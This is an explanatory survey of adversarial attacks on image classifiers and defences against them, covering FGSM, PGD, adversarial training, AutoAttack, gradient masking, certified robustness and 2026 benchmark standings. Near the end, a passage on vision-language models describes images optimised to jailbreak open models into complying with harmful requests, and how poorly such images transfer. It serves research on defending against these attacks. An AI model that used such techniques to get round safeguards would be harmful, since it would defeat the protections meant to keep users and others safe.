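# Adversarial perturbations against image classifiers, and whether internal abstract features can defend against them

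## What are adversarial perturbations and internal features?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model make a mistake without changing the input's true class. The most studied cases involve image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "dog" or "keyboard". For example, an attacker might change the colour values of a dog photograph too slightly for a person to notice, causing a classifier that labelled the original correctly to return "ostrich". The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

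Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep neural networks. By 2004, researchers had described how spammers got past linear spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. The work covered here begins with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial example". The researchers searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a class they had chosen. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was barely visible. This was puzzling because the same networks classified new photographs well. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in regions of image space that are too improbable to appear in a test set, yet close to almost every test image. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy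 (2014) argued for a simpler cause, the networks' nearly linear behaviour, and used it to derive a single-step attack.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing these values by 255 and putting them in one list turns the image into a vector $x$ with entries between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so $x$ has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Images from the larger ImageNet collection are often used at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 entries. A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ of the same length as $x$, and the attacked image is $x + \delta$.

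The classifier is a chain of layers, each a function of the output of the one before:

$$\phi(x) = \phi_K(\dots \phi_2(\phi_1(x)) \dots)$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies networks in which a typical layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input, sets negative responses to zero (an operation called ReLU) and sometimes keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The last layer outputs one score per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

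Training a network requires a measure of its error, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for the input image and $y$ for the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when $p_y$, the probability the network gives the correct class, is near one. The backpropagation algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation can also compute how the loss would change with each colour value in the image. These slopes form the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixels in a way that increases the loss.

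### What counts as an adversarial example

Write $f(x)$ for the predicted class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the definition in common use. Around the image lies a ball of allowed inputs,

$$\mathbb{B}_p(x, \varepsilon) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

and an $x'$ in that ball is an adversarial example if $f(x') \neq f(x)$, in an untargeted attack, or if $f(x') = y_{\text{target}}$ for a class the attacker picked beforehand, in a targeted attack. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The subscript $p$ names the norm, which is to say the way of measuring size.

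Most papers measure the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so every colour value may move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of its range. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let an attacker change three colour values across their entire range and leave the other 3,069 untouched.

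The ball stands in for the condition that matters, which is that the true class has not changed. This works for small budgets but fails for large ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. They also treat the ℓ∞ ball as a first approximation to perceptual similarity and leave better measures to future work. Many changes that would not affect how a person classifies the image, such as a small rotation, lie far outside the ball.

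Szegedy and colleagues had set the problem up the other way round, fixing the target class $l$ and minimising $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x + r) = l$, with every entry of $x + r$ between 0 and 1. The minimum is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that the network classifies as $l$. Finding it exactly is hard when $f$ is a deep network, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS), which was slow.

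### Following the gradient

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, replaces that search with a formula:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball could raise it more.

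The formula works well on networks without special training. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 gave a small neural network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily when pixels change by a quarter of their range.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the same step many times and recomputes the gradient after each:

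$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathbb{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the result to the allowed ball. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection is clipping. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the budget is 8, and each step changes the value by 2. The value can rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128, but clipping stops it from going higher. Later steps can still lower it. In practice the attacker also clips to the valid range of colours. A targeted version decreases the loss for the target class instead of increasing the loss for the true class.

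Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points inside the ball, because a single start might end on a poor local peak. They repeated the run 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. Taking more steps did strengthen the attack. A CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained (trained on attacked images with their correct labels) correctly classified 56.1% of test images attacked with one gradient-sign step, and 45.8% of those attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

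### Why small changes add up

The linear explanation is easiest to follow on a classifier with a single layer. Let its score be $w^\top x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. Within an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest change comes from $\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which makes every term of the sum positive. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) sets out this argument before disputing it.

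Suppose a linear classifier compares "cat" with "dog" using 3,072 colour values, each with a weight of size 0.01. If every value changes by 8/255 in the direction that favours "cat", each change adds only about 0.0003 to the log-odds, but together they add 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, enough to multiply the odds of "cat" over "dog" by 2.6. If each change has a random sign instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of values, and √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017 barely changes the odds. Both perturbations change every colour value by the same amount, and a person could not tell them apart, but the first shifts the log-odds about 55 times as much as the second.

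That ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so it rises with resolution. At 150,528 inputs it is nearly 390.

This explains a result from Szegedy and colleagues. On MNIST, they added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right, but a chosen perturbation about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The explanation also fits a test of the linear case by Goodfellow and colleagues, which showed that the effect doesn't require a deep or complex model. They trained a logistic regression model, which has only one layer of weights, to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after the sign perturbation.

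Whether a change of 0.96 is enough to alter the classification depends on the image's original score. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the image, the terms in that score would mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.3 in this example, and the attack would outweigh it. A trained classifier's weights do line up with its images, so its margin may be several times larger.

The argument has been proved for networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step of ℓ2 length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ flips an untrained convolutional network's two-class decision with probability at least 0.95, where $d$ is the number of input values, provided most of those values are not close to zero. Up to constants, no shorter step would work in general. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers,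 widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth substitute for ReLU. Because the networks are untrained, the result shows that high dimension alone can produce the weakness, but not that it is the whole cause in networks that people use.

Trained deep networks are not linear, which is a problem for the linear explanation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is exactly a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed every region boundary on the straight line from an image to its gradient-sign counterpart, for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The line crossed many boundaries, usually more than a line of equal length in a random direction, whereas the linear explanation, read literally, predicts that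 both ends lie in one region. The slopes along the line differed from the slope at the original image by over 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the line crossed up to five times fewer boundaries, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

Still, the gradient-sign step did change the label on those images. The linear example explains how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a visible change in the output, but on this evidence, I think it becomes a poor description of a deep network as the attacker's budget grows. Results from Mądry and colleagues support this reading. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step lands near what PGD finds, while at larger budgets they saw successful perturbations that pointed partly against the initial gradient.

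### Transfer

An attack made against one model often fools another as well, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They made perturbations against one network and scaled them up to a fixed strength (a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel). These caused 98% error on a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, and 43% error on a network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same strength caused under 3% error. Before scaling, the perturbations caused 26.2% and 5.9% error respectively, so transfer depends on the perturbation's strength.

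Because adversarial examples transfer between models, an attacker doesn't need a white-box attack, which requires knowing the model's weights. The attacker can train a substitute model and use the examples that fool it. A theory of adversarial examples also has to explain transfer, so it can't rely on quirks of one network, which would not carry over to another. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights. They found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, the two models predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

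### Activations, neurons and features

Between the input pixels and the output logits, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called its activations. We write $h(x)$ for the vector of one layer's activations on an image $x$. A neuron, or unit, is a single entry of that vector. In a convolutional layer, the entries that one filter produces at all positions form a channel.

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one recognisable property of the image. Often it does not: single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually model a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in activation space. In the formulation of Stevinson and colleagues,

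$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present in image $x$. If "floppy ear" is a feature, then two images that differ mainly in their ears should have activations that differ mainly along one direction. A layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and then the directions cannot all be perpendicular. The linear picture is a hypothesis with a good deal of support, much of it from language models, and some researchers argue that certain concepts need curved or multi-dimensional structures.

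Researchers commonly use two tools to find such directions. The first is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict labels that a person supplies, such as whether an image shows floppy ears. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the output changes.

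A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write its two halves as

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}.$$

The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder computes an approximation $\hat{h}$ by adding up the columns of $W_{dec}$, weighted by the entries of $z$. Each column corresponds to one feature. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. After training, a person names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

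The names given to features in vision models tend to describe object parts, textures and attributes, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). Researchers dispute how far to trust these names. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top-activating images can mislead when a feature does not correspond to any one location in the image. Chiaburu and colleagues built an automatic test in which a language model infers a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, then predicts the feature's activations on other images. The standard measures of sparse autoencoder quality did not correlate with the test scores or with one another, so a sparse feature that reconstructs well may still mean little to a person.

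In an older study, Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most activated single neurons, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. Both sets looked equally coherent. They concluded that meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons. One might also conclude that a set of similar-looking images is weak evidence of a feature, since a random direction can produce one.

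### From edges to dogs

The broad progression from simple features to whole objects through the layers of a convolutional network is well documented. Zeiler and Fergus traced strong activations back to the pixels that caused them in a network trained on ImageNet. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs in varied poses. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) shows comparable channels in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, where an earlier layer responds to curved lines, webbing and spots, and a middle layer to pointy dog snouts and the tops of screws. The results depend somewhat on the method. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, notes that techniques that start from the network's weights, without a dataset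 of images, do not always recover edges in the lowest layers.

From here on, "abstract feature" means a feature that responds to an object part, an object or an idea across many appearances. A feature that detects dog faces is abstract in this sense, but one that detects 45-degree edges is not.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers use such features. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, activity in the strongest layer-5 channel fell, and so did the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball". Their other examples are less clear. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to lettering, while the class probability depended most on a wheel. The images that activated another channel most strongly seemed to have nothing in common,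 but the channel turned out to respond to the grass behind the objects.

### The hope

Internal features might help defend against adversarial perturbations because an imperceptible change to a picture of a dog leaves the dog's ears and muzzle intact. A network that based its answer on ears and muzzles should therefore not be fooled. Even if its last layer answered "ostrich", the ear and muzzle features in earlier layers should still be active, and their mismatch with the label should reveal the attack. The idea is attractive partly because networks already seem to contain such features.

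People may still see the ears in a perturbed image, but that doesn't mean the network's ear feature is still active. That feature is a number the network computes from pixels, through the same kind of layers that produce the logits, and it has a gradient with respect to the pixels just as the loss does. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, could stretch a small change. The limits range from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and over eight layers they multiply to almost 800,000. Real perturbations need not come near these limits, and a large limit does not prove that an attack exists. But with limits this large, the architecture does not guarantee that a change too small to see in the image will stay small by the time it reaches the features for ears.

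Pictures of what activates a feature don't show whether it will hold steady under an attack. They come from ordinary photographs, and Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that such pictures don't explain a network's behaviour on any other inputs. Researchers have to attack a dog-face feature, for example, to find out whether it holds steady.

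## How are defences tested, and how robust are today's best classifiers?

Any defence built on internal features competes with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images and needs no theory of features. Most later defences build on this method, according to *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), and the classifiers with the best published scores use it.

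### Training on attacked images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the objective as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. In the notation used above,

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i),$$

where $D$ is the training set and every image gets its own $\delta$. The inner maximisation is the attack: with the weights fixed, PGD looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the usual weight update, computed on the attacked images. The training program discards the perturbations after each update, because they targeted a network that no longer exists, and makes new ones for the next batch.

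Suppose adding faint diagonal stripes to photos of dogs makes a classifier label them as ostriches. Training the classifier on the striped photos with the label "dog" weakens its response to the stripes, so the next attack has to use another pattern. If training goes well, the attacker eventually finds no pattern within the allowed perturbation size that works on most training images.

PGD only approximates the worst-case perturbation, and a network trained against a weak attack may not withstand stronger ones. But if Mądry and colleagues were right that other gradient attacks can't do much better than PGD, a network that withstands PGD should withstand them too.

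Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps per weight update takes about eight times as much computation as normal training. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times. Training with a single gradient-sign step takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 could resist the one-step attack and still fail against PGD. *SORA* (2026) presents a single-step method that reached 18.56% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 57.26% clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images).

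Wang and colleagues saved computation by training first on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. For a mid-sized vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the second stage raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%.

### What a robustness score measures

A robustness score means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The usual threat model assumes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the classifier, and lets them change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount (an ℓ∞ ball). Robustness to these changes may not extend to other kinds. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench* with 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially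 trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the common corruptions they test.

Even within the ball, testers can't measure robust accuracy directly. Let $d^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify $x$. The true robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images with $d^*(x) > \varepsilon$. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the perturbation an attack finds may not be the smallest one that works. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a high figure can reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

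AutoAttack reduces this uncertainty by running four attacks in sequence and counting an image as robust only if all four fail. The first two are forms of PGD that set their own step sizes. One raises the cross-entropy loss, which can fail when a network's logits are very large. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, but can push the probability of the predicted class so close to one that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The other avoids this problem by using a ratio of differences between logits, in which the factor of 1,000 cancels. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified.

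Measured robustness depends on the attack used. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an adversarially trained network had 58% robust accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images under a simple PGD attack. The first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both variants of PGD, lowered this to 52%. The network had classified 46 of the images correctly before the attack. The first variant, run once, fooled it on 19 of those and the second on one more, which left 26 correct.

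RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues maintain, uses AutoAttack for its standard scores. To keep those scores meaningful, it accepts only defences that generally have non-zero input gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. The maintainers exclude other defences on the grounds that they often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and record the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for it.

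### How defences with high scores failed

A defence might round every colour value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. Changing a pixel slightly usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it. This is called gradient masking, and adversarial examples still exist because a change of a few steps can move many pixels over a rounding threshold. An adaptive attacker can find them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful.

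*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced BPDA and examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and this result did much to make it the standard defence.

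A defence may be masking gradients if a one-step attack does more damage than PGD, which ought to be at least as strong; if an attack without gradients, or one transferred from another model, beats a white-box attack; or if accuracy stays well above chance when the perturbation budget is large enough to turn every image grey. A defence without these symptoms may still be vulnerable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. These defences had been published at leading conferences, and their designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. An adaptive attack later broke self-ensembling, in which intermediate layers vote on the label.

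RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table lists such failures at the bottom. One entry, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 18.50%, and more restarts, mostly of the gradient-free Square Attack, reduced it to 7.40%. An adaptive attack on a different network with the same defence reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%. Another entry, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), tried to gain robustness by shaping the network's internal activations. Its clean accuracy is 89.16% and its robust accuracy is 0.28%.

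More recent cases are less dramatic but more useful for judging new proposals, because they start from a network that is already robust. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in internal activations, raised the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA then reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. Another defence attached a neural differential equation to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy. The combined network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks transferred from the original network lowered this to 64.20%.

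By contrast, other attacks lowered the scores of plain adversarially trained networks in the same table by at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to measure robustness fairly well for networks that differ only in how they were trained, but poorly for networks with an added mechanism that alters the gradients. Most defences based on internal features add such a mechanism.

### Defences that come with a proof

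A certified defence proves that no attack within the perturbation budget can succeed. One method computes, layer by layer, a lower and upper bound on each activation across all allowed images. If the lower bound on the true class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, the label can't change. The bounds are usually too loose, because they assume that all activations can reach their extremes together, and the error grows with each layer. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the bounds tight, which lowers their accuracy. A certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 44.73% clean accuracy and a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. The best known attack leaves it with 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, but most adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench table do better under attack.

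Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), works with networks too large for such bounds. It classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. If the winning label has probability at least $p_A > 1/2$, no perturbation with ℓ2 length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is 0.58, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. But this guarantee covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.58/√3,072, or about 2.7/255, a third of the usual ℓ∞ budget. The defender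 also has to run the network many times per image, and because $p_A$ is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was an adversarially trained convolutional network from 2024. It was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 300 million synthetic ones. The top model that month for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, dated from 2023 and was trained with 50 million synthetic images. In May 2026, a vision transformer led RobustBench's ImageNet list, where the perturbation budget is half as large as for the CIFAR datasets.

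Wang and colleagues report a much higher ImageNet figure for AdvXL, a vision transformer with a billion parameters. They tested it with AutoAttack on 5,000 images, following RobustBench's procedure, but RobustBench does not list the model, so the figure is self-reported.

| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
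| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | AdvXL (self-reported) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Ordinary networks on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists score zero at these budgets. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, and the record has since risen by nearly 30 points. On CIFAR-10, attacks within the budget still change the leading network's answer for about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly. On CIFAR-100, the share is over two-fifths.

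MeanSparse is less robust than first reported. An adaptive attack cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%. On ImageNet, its original score was 62.12%, but Croce and colleagues now list 58.92%. It leads none of the three lists by best known robust accuracy.

Much of the progress came from scale. When Wang and colleagues moved from a mid-sized transformer trained on ImageNet to a larger one also trained on over a billion web images, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3%. Training the larger model took about 77 times as much computation. More varied data helped even without longer training. Replacing ImageNet with a larger version added 1.4 points when the number of training samples processed stayed the same. AdvXL kept 70.4% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

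These rankings depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues computed robust accuracy over a range of budgets and found that nearly every defence changed rank when the budget differed from the one RobustBench uses. On ImageNet, all ten models they compared under the ℓ∞ norm moved by at least two places. Judged by the whole curve of accuracy against budget, their own sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences in the ℓ∞ norm and on at least 12 of 13 in the ℓ2 norm. A lead of one percentage point or less at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

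### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy, but rarely what a comparable network would achieve without adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists, subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of the robust model. Bunzel used several references, including the best ordinary classifier on record and one with the same architecture. For 94 of the 184 models matched by architecture, nobody had published a score for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one.

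| List | Robust models | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The gaps are in percentage points. The gaps to the best ordinary model overstate how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because they also reflect differences in architecture and training data. Bunzel tried to remove the data difference by leaving out models with extra training data, but the best ImageNet score remained 91.00%. That score belongs to CoCa, which trained on billions of images and was evidently not filtered out.

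The matched comparison is better, but it has a bias in the other direction. Some robust models were trained on millions of extra images, while the ordinary network of the same design may have had only the standard training set, so the gap could be wider with equal data. Bunzel also took the ordinary scores from published papers and code collections instead of retraining the networks, and there are only ten exact matches for CIFAR-100.

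Averages over all 186 models include many old ones, and newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust models on the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 list average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. Combining networks can narrow this gap further. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is four points lower than that of the most robust model, and its clean accuracy is one and a half points higher. The gap remains large on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust models average 21.21 points below the best ordinary one in clean accuracy.

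### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words, are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) shows that perturbations with budgets as small as 1/255 can change the captions produced by the open model OpenFlamingo. The attack is PGD with a loss based on the probability of a chosen sentence instead of a class.

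Adversarial images transfer less reliably between vision-language models than between image classifiers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues optimised images to make open models comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were optimised against but rarely on others, unless the two models were very similar. This offers some protection to proprietary models, whose weights attackers don't have. It is weak evidence that those models are robust, since only their developers have the weights needed for a white-box test.

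## What does a perturbation do to the activations inside the network?

A change of 8/255 per colour value is small at the input, but it can grow in the layers that follow. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, track its size with a perturbation-to-signal ratio. For layer $l$, with activations $h_l$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PSR}_l = \frac{\|h_l(x) - h_l(x+\delta)\|_p}{\|h_l(x)\|_p}.$$

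A ratio of 0.05 means the attack has changed the layer's activations by a twentieth of their size, and a ratio of 1 means the change is as large as the activations.

Suppose most colour values in an image are around 0.5. The ratio of a perturbation of 8/255 to these values is then about 0.06. If every layer raised this ratio by 30%, it would reach 0.86 after ten layers. Random noise of the same size would usually grow much less, because each layer stretches some directions and shrinks others, and noise spreads over all of them. An attacker who follows the gradient concentrates the perturbation in directions that the layers together amplify into a higher loss.

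Measurements on trained networks show the change building up with depth. Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared each layer's activations on ordinary images with its activations on the attacked versions. They used a score called centred kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

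Each row of $X$ holds the activations for one ordinary image, and the same row of $Y$ holds those for its attacked version. Both matrices are centred so that every column averages zero. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the pattern of similarities among the attacked images matches that among the ordinary ones, and near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

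In networks without adversarial training, the score stayed high in the early layers (as much as a third of the network on two subsets of ImageNet) and fell almost to zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

### Promotion and suppression

To change a label, an attack has to lower the true class's logit, raise another class's logit, or do both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the share of each. They divided an attacked ImageNet photograph into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. Let $d_0$ be the amount by which the true class's logit then recovers, and $d_t$ the amount by which the target class's logit drops. The ratio

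$$r = \log_2 (d_t / d_0)$$

is above 1 when the square's perturbation works mainly by promoting the target, and below −1 when it works mainly by suppressing the true class. For example, if cleaning one square raises the "badger" logit by 0.5 and lowers the "computer" logit by 2, then $r = 2$.

In one attack that turned "badger" into "computer", most squares promoted the target. Suppression of the true label tended to concentrate where the original photograph had supported that label, such as a spaniel's face, and promotion of the target where the attacked photograph supported the target. When Xu and colleagues confined an attack that turned "flatworm" into "knot" to the area that had supported "flatworm", the strongest local perturbation had to grow from 0.25 to 1.2 in ℓ2 norm, so erasing the evidence for the true class was, at least in that example, an inefficient way to reach the target.

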